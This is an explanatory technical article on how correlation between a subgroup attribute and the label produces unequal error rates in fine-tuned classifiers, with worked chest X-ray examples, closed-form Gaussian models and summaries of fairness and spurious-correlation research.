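# How the correlation between a subgroup attribute and the label drives performance gaps in fine-tuned classifiers

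## What is a subgroup performance gap, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "disease" or "no disease" for an X-ray, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. An attribute (A) is a property that divides the data, such as the sex of the person in an image or the dialect of a comment, and the examples that share one value of it form a subgroup. A subgroup performance gap is a difference between subgroups in how often, or in which direction, the classifier errs. Y is the true label and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. With two labels, Y = 1 means the positive one, usually the thing people are looking for, such as disease.

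Subgroup performance gaps are common when the attribute and label are correlated in the training data. Researchers in algorithmic fairness and spurious correlations have studied these gaps largely separately, and the same classifier can do well on one of their measures and badly on another.

### From a pre-trained network to a classifier

Many classifiers start from a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of images or text. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

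Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. The usual method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Every example counts equally in the average, regardless of its subgroup.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the pre-trained representation and g is the last layer. Last-layer fine-tuning, also known as linear probing, freezes h and trains only g. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), for example, trains a logistic regression on the frozen output of the network's penultimate layer. Linear probing can reweight the features that h already provides but cannot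 change them. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in both h and g.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies in between. Its best-known form is low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A (a different A from the attribute). If W is 1,024 by 1,024 and the thin matrices have width 16, this means training 32,768 numbers instead of about a million. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning had equivalent overall accuracy on a 400-million-parameter text encoder when the same search chose the learning rate for each. This result doesn't show how the errors are distributed across subgroups.

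### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, half come from a portable scanner, which staff wheel to the beds of very ill patients, and half come from a fixed scanner in the radiology department. Scanner type is the attribute and disease is the label.

| | Disease (Y = 1) | No disease (Y = 0) | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
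| Fixed scanner | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |

The base rate of a subgroup is the share of it that has the positive label, P(Y = 1 | A = a). In the X-ray table, the base rates are 80% and 20%, and their difference, 60 percentage points, measures the attribute-label correlation. With two labels and two subgroups, attribute and label are statistically independent exactly when this difference is zero. Datasets with more labels or more attribute values need a different measure. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). The X-ray table scores 0.28 on this measure, so a reported correlation strength is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

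Each of the four inner entries is a cell, the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value. The majority cells are those that follow the correlation, here the 800 images that are either portable with disease or fixed without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and calls every portable image diseased and every fixed image healthy would be right on all 800. It would be wrong on the other 200, which make up the minority cells. Minority cells can be much smaller in practice. The smallest in Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this problem, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

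A "majority" cell is one that agrees with the correlation, and it is not necessarily larger. If 10% of portable images and 1% of fixed ones showed disease, healthy portable images would be a minority cell even though they made up 90% of portable images.

Correlation also differs from allocation, which is the share of a fixed-size fine-tuning set that comes from each subgroup. The X-ray table has an even allocation, with 500 examples from each subgroup, but the correlation is still strong.

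### Error rates, accuracy and the worst cell

Suppose that a fine-tuned classifier makes the following predictions on these images.

| Cell | Images | Predicted disease | Predicted no disease | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, disease | 400 | 396 | 4 | 99% |
| Portable, no disease | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Fixed, disease | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Fixed, no disease | 400 | 4 | 396 | 99% |

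The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative examples that the classifier labels positive. It is 40% for the portable scanner (40 out of 100) and 1% for the fixed scanner (4 out of 400). The false-negative rate is the share of truly positive examples that the classifier labels negative. It is 1% for the portable scanner (4 out of 400) and 40% for the fixed scanner (40 out of 100). Error rates computed separately for each subgroup are called group-conditional error rates.

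Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the comparison of these rates into a fairness criterion, equalized odds. A classifier satisfies it if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. With two labels this comes to

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1,

that is, the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate in every subgroup. The X-ray classifier fails by 39 points on each.

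Subgroup accuracy is the share of a subgroup's examples that the classifier gets right, whatever their label. For the portable scanner it is (396 + 60) / 500, or 91.2%.

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any cell, here 60%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it alongside average accuracy because a model can score well on average while failing consistently on a rare cell. With two labels, accuracy on a negative cell is one minus that subgroup's false-positive rate, and accuracy on a positive cell is one minus its false-negative rate, so worst-group accuracy is one minus the largest of the four error rates. Equalized odds instead compares each error rate between the two subgroups.

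Cell-level measures are noisy. An accuracy of 60% on a cell of 100 images has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and taking the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to make the worst cell look worse than it is.

### When the measures disagree

Accuracy on the fixed-scanner subgroup is (60 + 396) / 500, which is also 91.2%, so the X-ray classifier has no accuracy gap. However, 40 of its 44 false positives are portable-scanner patients, who face unnecessary follow-up, and 40 of its 44 false negatives are fixed-scanner patients, whose disease goes undetected.

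The errors cancel because subgroup accuracy is a weighted average of two cell accuracies, with the base rate as the weight:

accuracy = base rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate).

The portable scanner gives 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 and the fixed scanner gives 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.99, both of which equal 0.912.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. A more conservative classifier might miss 40% of disease cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy patients, regardless of scanner. The table compares it with the uneven classifier above.

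| Measure | Uneven classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, portable scanner | 91.2% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy, fixed scanner | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Gap in subgroup accuracy | 0 points | 23.4 points |
| Gap in false-positive rate | 39 points | 0 points |
| Gap in false-negative rate | 39 points | 0 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The cautious classifier meets equalized odds exactly but has a large accuracy gap, because most portable-scanner patients are ill and it tends to miss illness. Compared with the other classifier, it does equally well on fixed-scanner patients, but among portable-scanner patients false alarms fall from 40 to 1 and missed cases of disease rise from 4 to 160. Worst-group accuracy is the same for both classifiers. Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds enforces that "the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". That is true within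 each label, but overall accuracy still differs between subgroups unless their base rates match or the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) lists equality of accuracy and equality of odds as separate criteria. When base rates differ, impossibility theorems limit how many such criteria an imperfect classifier can meet at once.

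The same pattern appears in milder form in real predictions. COMPAS is a risk score that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It is based on a questionnaire, not a fine-tuned network, but subgroup gaps are calculated the same way. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give an accuracy of 63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants, a gap of about three points. The false-positive rates were 44.9% and 23.5%, respectively, and the false-negative rates were 28.0% and 47.7%.

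Subgroup accuracy also changes with the makeup of the test data, even if the classifier stays the same. On a test set with 250 X-rays in every cell, the uneven classifier's accuracy drops from 91.2% to 79.5% for both scanners, while its error rates and worst-group accuracy do not change.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) made essentially this comparison by fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained language model, to detect toxic comments. Toxicity and the mention of gender agreed in 87.5% of the training examples. Average accuracy was 88.6% on data with the same correlation and 72.6% on data without it, but the accuracy gap between comments that mention gender and comments that do not was near zero on both (1.6 and 0.4 points). These figures imply an accuracy of roughly 94% where toxicity and the mention of gender agree and 51% where they disagree.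 The two subgroups would therefore differ by around 40 points in each error rate, even though their accuracies are almost equal. The differences in error rates do not always cancel out in this way. In the same study's chest X-ray task, where the attribute was a pacemaker, the accuracy gap was 5.8 points on data with the correlation and 22 points on data without it.

### Two meanings of "group"

Fairness research usually compares subgroups, such as all women with all men, or women without the disease with men without it. Research on spurious correlations compares cells, which are combinations of a label and an attribute value. Both fields use the word "group" for what they compare. Sagawa and colleagues call each cell a group, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses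 the same definition. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use only two groups, majority and minority. Yang and colleagues note that researchers define subpopulations by attribute and label together, by label alone or by attribute alone, and that these choices can lead to vastly different problems. Terminology also varies within fairness research, where Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

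The two usages reflect different concerns. In the literature on spurious correlations, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but may fail where people use the classifier. The input then contains core features, which the label produces regardless of the attribute (such as the shadow of a diseased lung), and spurious features, which reveal the attribute and predict the label only through the correlation (such as the look of a portable scan). The natural test is whether the classifier still works in the cells where the correlation predicts the wrong label. Fairness researchers often start from base rates that differ between groups in the population itself, as loan default rates may, and ask which groups bear the errors.

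The choice of subgroups also affects how well attempts to close the gap work. Alloula and colleagues built datasets in which one attribute was correlated with the label and a second was not, but the correlation was stronger in one of the second attribute's subgroups (95% of examples agreeing, against 80%). Ordinary training left an accuracy gap of 6.4 points between those two subgroups, with the worse-off one at 70.5%. Giving the two subgroups equal weight in training, or giving extra weight to whichever had the higher loss, left the gap at 7.2 points and the worse-off subgroup at 69.4%, averaged over both methods. Applying the same methods to groups defined by both the first attribute and the label reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised the worse-off subgroup's accuracy to 77.9%. The gap estimates vary by three to five points between training runs, so the rise from 6.4 to 7.2 may be noise,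 but the seven-point gain in accuracy is well outside the noise.

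## Why does a correlation between attribute and label make errors unequal?

The hypothetical X-ray classifier was wrong on 1% of the examples in the majority cells and 40% of those in the minority cells. Too little data or a poorly chosen network could cause such a gap. But even a flawless classifier with unlimited data will make unequal errors if it is trained to minimize average error and the attribute helps predict the label beyond what the rest of the input provides.

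### The simplest model

Suppose the label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1 equally often, and agree with probability p. The base rates of the two subgroups are then p and 1 − p. There is no correlation when p = 0.5, and the X-ray example has p = 0.8.

The classifier receives the attribute directly, as if the scanner printed its type in the corner of the image. It also receives one core feature x, which is normally distributed with mean y × m and variance 1. Positive examples center on +m and negative ones on −m, so m measures how well the core feature separates the labels. Given the label, x does not depend on the attribute, so disease looks the same on both scanners.

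Bayes' rule gives the classifier with the lowest average error. It adds up the evidence for a positive label, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, and predicts positive when the total is above zero. There are two pieces of evidence:

- **The attribute.** Among examples with a = +1, the odds of a positive label are p to 1 − p. Their logarithm is L = ln(p/(1 − p)). For a = −1 it is −L, so the attribute contributes a × L.
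- **The core feature.** The two normal densities at x have the ratio exp(−(x − m)²/2) / exp(−(x + m)²/2), which simplifies to exp(2mx). The core feature contributes 2mx.

The best classifier therefore predicts positive when 2mx + aL > 0, or x > −aL/2m, so each subgroup has its own threshold. With m = 1 and p = 0.8, L is 1.39, and the classifier predicts positive for x > −0.69 when a = +1 but only for x > 0.69 when a = −1.

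A positive example in a majority cell has a = +1, and the classifier misses it when x falls below −L/2m. A positive example in a minority cell has a = −1, and the classifier misses it when x falls below +L/2m. Since x has mean m, the two error rates are

majority cells: Φ(−m − L/2m)

minority cells: Φ(−m + L/2m)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Negative examples give the same two rates by symmetry.

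| Core strength m | Agreement p | Error, majority cells | Error, minority cells | Average error | Average error if the classifier ignores a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.7% | 68.2% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 1.0% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
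| 3 | 0.95 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.13% |

The gap grows with p and shrinks as the core feature gets stronger, because a larger m both moves the examples further from the threshold and reduces the shift L/2m. Minority error passes 50% when L exceeds 2m², the average evidence that the core feature supplies for the true label. This happens at p = 0.88 for m = 1 and at p = 0.9997 for m = 2.

The classifier therefore violates equalized odds. At m = 1 and p = 0.8, the false-positive and false-negative rates each differ by 33 percentage points between the two subgroups, but accuracy is the same in both, as it was for the X-ray classifier.

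### What the average gains and the minority cells lose

A classifier that ignores the attribute uses a threshold of zero for everyone. Using the attribute to set a separate threshold for each group can lower the average error. Moving the two thresholds slightly apart corrects some errors in the majority cells and creates some in the minority cells, at first at the same rate per example. There are more majority examples whenever p is above 0.5, so the average error falls. It keeps falling until the shift reaches L/2m.

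With m = 1 and p = 0.95, a classifier that ignores the attribute makes about 1,587 errors per 10,000 examples, while the best classifier makes 405. Errors fall from 1,507 to 64 in the majority cells but rise from 79 to 341 in the minority cells, which contain 5% of each subgroup. Accuracy rises from 84% to 96% in both subgroups, so comparing subgroup accuracies would show only an improvement.

The last part of the shift is a particularly bad deal for them:

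| Threshold shift (m = 1, p = 0.95) | Average error | Error, minority cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| 1.47 (lowest average error) | 4.0% | 68.2% |

Moving from a shift of 1 to the optimum raises average accuracy by 0.6 points but lowers accuracy in the minority cells by 18 points. A classifier with slightly lower average accuracy could therefore have much more equal accuracy across cells.

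The extreme case is the rule from the X-ray example, which copies the attribute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) uses this rule as a reference point. At p = 0.95, the rule has an average error of 5%, only one percentage point worse than the best classifier at m = 1. Average accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the two, even though the rule gets every minority example wrong.

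Errors are also concentrated in the minority cells. In the example with 405 errors, those cells hold 5% of the examples and 84% of the errors. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) derives the minority cells' share of errors for a classifier whose prediction matches the attribute with probability 1 − ε in every cell. The share is (1 − ε)(1 − p) / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)), or 72% for p = 0.95 and ε = 0.02.

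### When the attribute is hard to read

A classifier usually has to infer the attribute from the input, which may not reveal it clearly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, modeled this with a noisy spurious feature alongside the noisy core feature, mainly to study memorization in large models. In the one-dimensional version, the spurious feature s is normal with mean a × k and variance 1, so a larger k makes the attribute easier to infer from s. Their default simulation had 100 core and 100 spurious dimensions, equivalent to m = 1 and k = 10 in the one-dimensional version, so the input revealed the attribute almost perfectly.

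The ideal classifier now adds to 2mx the evidence

ln[(p·exp(ks) + (1 − p)·exp(−ks)) / ((1 − p)·exp(ks) + p·exp(−ks))].

This is close to zero when s is ambiguous and levels off at +L or −L when s is clear, so even a perfect reading of the attribute contributes no more than L.

The last layer of a network takes a weighted sum, however, and a weighted sum of x and s cannot level off. Most of the closed-form results are therefore about linear classifiers, which predict positive when mx + rks > 0. The number r sets the reliance on the spurious feature. At r = 0 the classifier ignores it, and at r = 1 it trusts it as if the attribute always matched the label. The error rates are

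majority cells: Φ(−(m² + rk²) / √(m² + r²k²))

minority cells: Φ(−(m² − rk²) / √(m² + r²k²)).

Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, derived the accuracy of the best linear classifier in this model, and Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, give the formula cell by cell. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero shows that the best r solves

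L = ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) + 2rm²k² / (m² + r²k²).

The table gives the resulting errors for m = 1 and p = 0.95.

| Clarity of the spurious feature, k | Error, majority cells | Error, minority cells | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 23.5% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 42.3% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 72.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 72.6% | 4.5% |
| Attribute visible | 0.7% | 68.2% | 4.0% |

Noise in the spurious feature can narrow the gap but does not remove it. When the spurious feature is as noisy as the core feature (k = 1), the classifier misclassifies 42% of examples in the minority cells. At k = 2 and k = 3, minority error is higher than when the attribute is visible. This excess occurs because the classifier is linear. The ideal classifier caps the evidence from s at L, so its minority error cannot exceed 68.2%.

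### How recent results differ

Several recent papers give closed-form results for this model or close variants. They differ mostly in their choice of r, which determines whether p matters.

Wang and Wang choose r to maximize average accuracy on the training distribution. They prove that reliance on the spurious feature rises with the training correlation, as long as the spurious feature is not far stronger than the core one (k² < m² + 4√(m² + 1) + 4). Beyond that limit, and with p close to 1, several classifiers can be equally good, some relying on the core feature and others on the spurious one. A watermark that almost always appears with one label is an example of this case.

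They also varied the strengths of the two features on synthetic data while keeping the correlation fixed, with the attribute and label agreeing in 99.9% of training examples and 50% of test examples. Test accuracy was 52.8% for m² = 2 and k² = 5, 82.7% for m² = k² = 5, and 97.0% for m² = 5 and k² = 2. The formulas above give 57%, 83% and 94%, so the order is reliable but the first and last figures are less certain.

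Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, analyze the case in which the minority cells are almost empty. They assume that a network's representations are normally distributed within each cell, with the same covariance in every cell. The worst-group error then depends on how strongly the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction, minus how strongly they align with the core direction. In the one-dimensional model, this is the case r = 1, and the worst-group error is Φ((k² − m²)/√(m² + k²)). It exceeds 50% exactly when the spurious feature is clearer than the core feature. The formula doesn't include the correlation strength because the analysis takes it to its limit, so the result cannot show how the gap changes at moderate values of p.

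Garg and colleagues instead look for the linear classifier with the lowest worst-group error. It has r = 0 and an error of Φ(−m), whatever the values of p and k. No classifier, linear or not, can have a lower worst-group error in this model. The worst of the four cell errors is at least as large as their unweighted average, which is the error on a population with four cells of equal size. In that population the attribute carries no information about the label, so the lowest possible error is Φ(−m).

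This also casts doubt on their claim that separate classification heads can remove the difference. They calculate that two specialized classifiers, one for the majority cells and one for the minority cells, would each have an error of Φ(−√(m² + k²)). For m = 1 and k = 2 that is 1.3%, compared with 15.9% for the single classifier. But choosing the right classifier for an example requires knowing whether it follows the correlation, and anyone who knew that and could also read the attribute would already know the label.

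Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study a more realistic training problem, with a limited number of examples and many irrelevant features. Whitening rescales the features so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The paper derives the weights that a linear classifier reaches after whitening when there are more irrelevant features than examples, both numbers are large and the labels are balanced. If the core and spurious features are equally clear (k = m), the result simplifies to

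r = (2p − 1) / (1 + 4m²p(1 − p)).

This also rises with p and falls with m. For m = 1 and p = 0.95, it gives r = 0.76, which is the same to two decimals as the value that minimizes the average error.

Their own simulation used much clearer features, equivalent to m = k = 10, with p = 0.9. The formula then gives r = 0.02, and an ideal classifier would make almost no errors in any cell. Ordinary training without whitening still produced a classifier that relied heavily on the spurious feature, whose scale was five times larger, and did badly once the correlation was gone. That failure comes from which solution training reaches when there are more features than examples, and the trade-off between average and minority-cell error cannot explain it.

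A similar trade-off appears in regression, where the model predicts a number. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, assume that the label depends only on the core feature, plus noise unrelated to the spurious one. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by combining the spurious part of one example with the core part of an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still varies with the first example's label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, average reliance is zero, because the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond the core feature. Adding a penalty often improves predictions but also creates reliance. The penalty with the lowest test loss, on data like the training data, lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising as the penalty grows. The model with the best average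 performance can therefore rely on the spurious feature even when the core feature would suffice.

### When the correlation changes between training and use

Suppose a hospital trains the X-ray classifier where 95% of examples follow the correlation, and another hospital then uses it where the share is q. If the images within each cell look the same in both hospitals, the cell errors do not change. Only the mix of cells does, so the average error is

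q × (majority error) + (1 − q) × (minority error).

This is linear in q, as Wang and Wang also prove for their model. The table compares three classifiers for m = 1 and a visible attribute. The first keeps its training value of L, the second ignores the attribute, and the third replaces L with ln(q/(1 − q)).

| Share q that follows the correlation in use | Trained at 95%, unchanged | Ignores the attribute | Adjusted to q |
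|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.0% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 14.2% | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 54.7% | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.05 | 64.8% | 15.9% | 4.0% |

The unchanged classifier has a lower average error than the one that ignores the attribute when q is above about 0.77. Whether relying on the attribute increases average error therefore depends on how far the correlation may shift. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on q, so it is useful when the correlation in deployment is unknown.

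Changes in the training correlation affect error most when the correlation is near its extremes. On a balanced test set with m = 1, the error is 45.2% after training at p = 0.99 and 27.9% at p = 0.9, a difference of 17 points. Between p = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the difference is half a point. This happens because L changes at the rate 1/(p(1 − p)), which becomes very large as p approaches 1. The same factor appears in Wang and Wang's bound on how fast test accuracy can change. Adding a few counterexamples therefore reduces error much more in a dataset that has almost none than in one that is already close to joint balancing (p = 0.5).

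They also tested this curve on real networks. They estimated the strengths of the two features from the test accuracy of image classifiers trained at p = 0.9 and p = 0.999, then used the formula to predict accuracy at other values of p. The predictions were close to the average of ten training runs, including for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, two standard image networks. Because they fitted the feature strengths to two points on the curve, this result supports the curve's shape more than the Gaussian assumptions behind it.

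*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) turns the adjustment in the last column into a method. Its model estimates the probability of each combination of label and attribute. The method divides each probability by that combination's share of the training data and multiplies it by the combination's share in the new setting, which it estimates from unlabeled examples. In the simple model, this replaces the old L with the new one. The method requires attribute labels during training, well-calibrated probabilities, and inputs that are distributed the same way within each combination in both settings. A new scanner with a different image style would break the last condition.

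Sun and colleagues tested the approach on colored handwritten digits and chest X-rays, varying the correlation in the test data. The unadapted model performed worse the further the correlation moved from its training value. Models trained to ignore the attribute performed at a steady level. The adapted models outperformed them, especially when the test correlation was strongly positive or negative. The table shows this pattern.

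Adapting to the new correlation restores the average error rate but does not make error rates equal across cells. At q = 0.8, the adjusted classifier is wrong on 4.5% of examples in the cells that follow the correlation and 37.9% in those that do not. At q = 0.05, the cells that were in the minority during training have the lower error, 0.7%, compared with 68.2% for the former majority.

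## When does a correlation leave no gap, and when is there a gap without one?

A strong correlation between attribute and label does not always lead to unequal errors. In the simple model, a classifier that used only the core feature was wrong on 15.9% of the examples in every cell, whether 50% or 99% of the data followed the correlation. A classifier can also work better for one subgroup even when attribute and label are independent.

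### A condition that guarantees equal error rates

Let Z = h(X) be the network's representation of an input X. The condition is that, among examples with the same label, Z has the same distribution in both subgroups:

P(Z | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Z | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and y = 1.

For X-rays, this would mean that the representations contain no information about the scanner among diseased lungs or among healthy lungs. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston et al., 2019) shows that any classifier built on such a representation satisfies equalized odds.

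To prove it, let S be the set of representations that the classifier labels positive. Its false-positive rate in subgroup a is P(Z ∈ S | Y = 0, A = a), and its false-negative rate is 1 − P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1, A = a). Under the condition, neither probability depends on a, so each error rate is the same in both subgroups.

This argument does not use base rates, so the result holds for any strength of correlation and any last layer, including one trained on data in which attribute and label almost always agree. The only condition is that the last layer must not receive the attribute by another route, such as a separate threshold for each scanner.

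Real representations meet the condition only approximately. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the distance between the two subgroups' representations is at most e for each label, each error rate differs between the subgroups by at most e, because an error for a given label is the event that the representation falls in a particular set. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) gives the same bound for the sum of the two error-rate gaps. Alloula and colleagues use the distance to bound how much subgroup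 accuracy can change when the allocation changes.

No smaller bound holds for every classifier, since one that predicts positive exactly where the two distributions differ most can have a gap of e. A particular classifier may have a much smaller gap. In the earlier model with a noisy spurious feature, the distance is 2Φ(k) − 1, where k is the clarity of that feature. The table compares this distance with the gap of the best linear classifier for m = 1 and p = 0.95.

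| Clarity of the spurious feature, k | Total variation distance | Gap in each error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 10 points |
| 1 | 0.68 | 34 points |
| 2 | 0.95 | 70 points |

A classifier that gave the spurious feature no weight would have no gap in any row, but a classifier can also have equal error rates while giving the feature some weight. Even if the attribute can be recovered from a classifier's representation, the classifier may not use it.

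In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested the condition on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half the positive examples from one subgroup, usually the one with the lower base rate, and trained representations to match across subgroups within each label. The equalized-odds gap fell in six of the seven tasks, for example from 0.28 to 0.08 for predicting income and from 0.10 to 0.02 for detecting edema (fluid in the lungs). It rose from 0.20 to 0.28 on a crime dataset with fewer than 80 examples in one stratum. The matching was imperfect in every task, so the experiments tested the approximate version of the condition.

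They also trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with increasingly different base rates. As the proof predicts, the equalized-odds gap stayed about the same, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

Holding the label fixed is essential when matching the distribution of Z across subgroups. Many methods instead try to match the overall distribution, which removes all information about the attribute from Z. When base rates differ, this makes the representations of positive or negative examples differ between subgroups. On a Dutch census dataset, matching the overall distribution raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31, while matching within each label lowered it to 0.03.

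The condition can also fail for legitimate reasons. If patients on the portable scanner have more severe disease, a network that uses no information about the scanner will still represent their lungs differently. Parikh and colleagues point out that forcing the representations to match would then give patients with different severity the same representation. Whether ordinary fine-tuning comes close to meeting the condition depends on its training dynamics.

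### Equal error rates with unequal accuracy

Even when the condition holds exactly, subgroup accuracy can differ, as it did for the cautious X-ray classifier. Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a true-negative rate of 0.7 in both subgroups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The accuracies are

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76.

In general, with equal error rates,

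accuracy gap = difference in base rates × (true-positive rate − true-negative rate),

which here is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gap is never more than the difference in base rates times the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so a classifier that makes few errors of either type also has a small accuracy gap. This is one reason why Zhao and colleagues train on that sum instead of on average error.

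Base rates often explain only part of an accuracy gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find subgroups of chest X-rays on which a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) did unusually well or badly. Across these subgroups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and base rates from 0.08 to 0.61. But the true-positive rate, which does not depend on the base rate, also differed significantly in 6 of 17 subgroups. In one of them, the classifier labeled far too many hearts as enlarged, and its accuracy differed by 26 points from its accuracy on the other patients.

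### Noise, bias and variance

A performance gap can also arise without a correlation between attribute and label if a subgroup has noisier labels, less informative inputs, too few training examples, or a different rule linking inputs to labels. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) sorts such causes by splitting each subgroup's error into three parts.

Imagine retraining a classifier on many random training sets of the same size and letting the results vote on each input. The majority vote is the main prediction. Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the input and the attribute. Bias is 1 where the main prediction differs from the best one and 0 elsewhere. Variance is the share of retrained classifiers that disagree with the main prediction. Averaged over a subgroup's inputs, with suitable weights, these add up to its expected error, so

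gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The weights matter for classification. Suppose an input's label is positive 80% of the time and 75% of the retrained classifiers predict positive. The noise is 0.2, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.25. These add up to 0.45, but the expected error is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, because a classifier that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by chance. The formula therefore gives the noise a weight of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Where the main prediction is wrong, variance has a negative weight because disagreeing with that prediction reduces the expected error.

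| Part | What can make it differ between subgroups | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Few examples of one subgroup, or more varied inputs | More examples from the same distribution |
| Noise | Unreliable labels, or inputs that say less about the label | New input variables |
| Bias | A model that fits one subgroup's rule better | A more flexible model |

More data reliably reduces only the variance. It may also reduce bias if the model is flexible enough to eventually learn the best rule, but it cannot reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between subgroups, closing the gap without new information requires adding bias or variance. This can make predictions worse for the better-off subgroup.

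When the attribute is visible, the gap in the simple correlation model counts as noise in the split into bias, variance and noise, but only in the sense that the available inputs do not fully determine the label. The best classifier has no bias or variance, yet its error rates differ by 33 points at m = 1 and p = 0.8. A larger sample with the same correlation would not change this gap, but a clearer core feature would shrink it.

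Chen and colleagues applied the split to three datasets. The clearest case of a gap without a correlation came from predicting book ratings from 13,244 reviews. Books by women and books by men had the same average rating, 4.09, but only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Too few reviews of women's books can explain this gap, but when the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal, the error for women's books fell well below that for men's.

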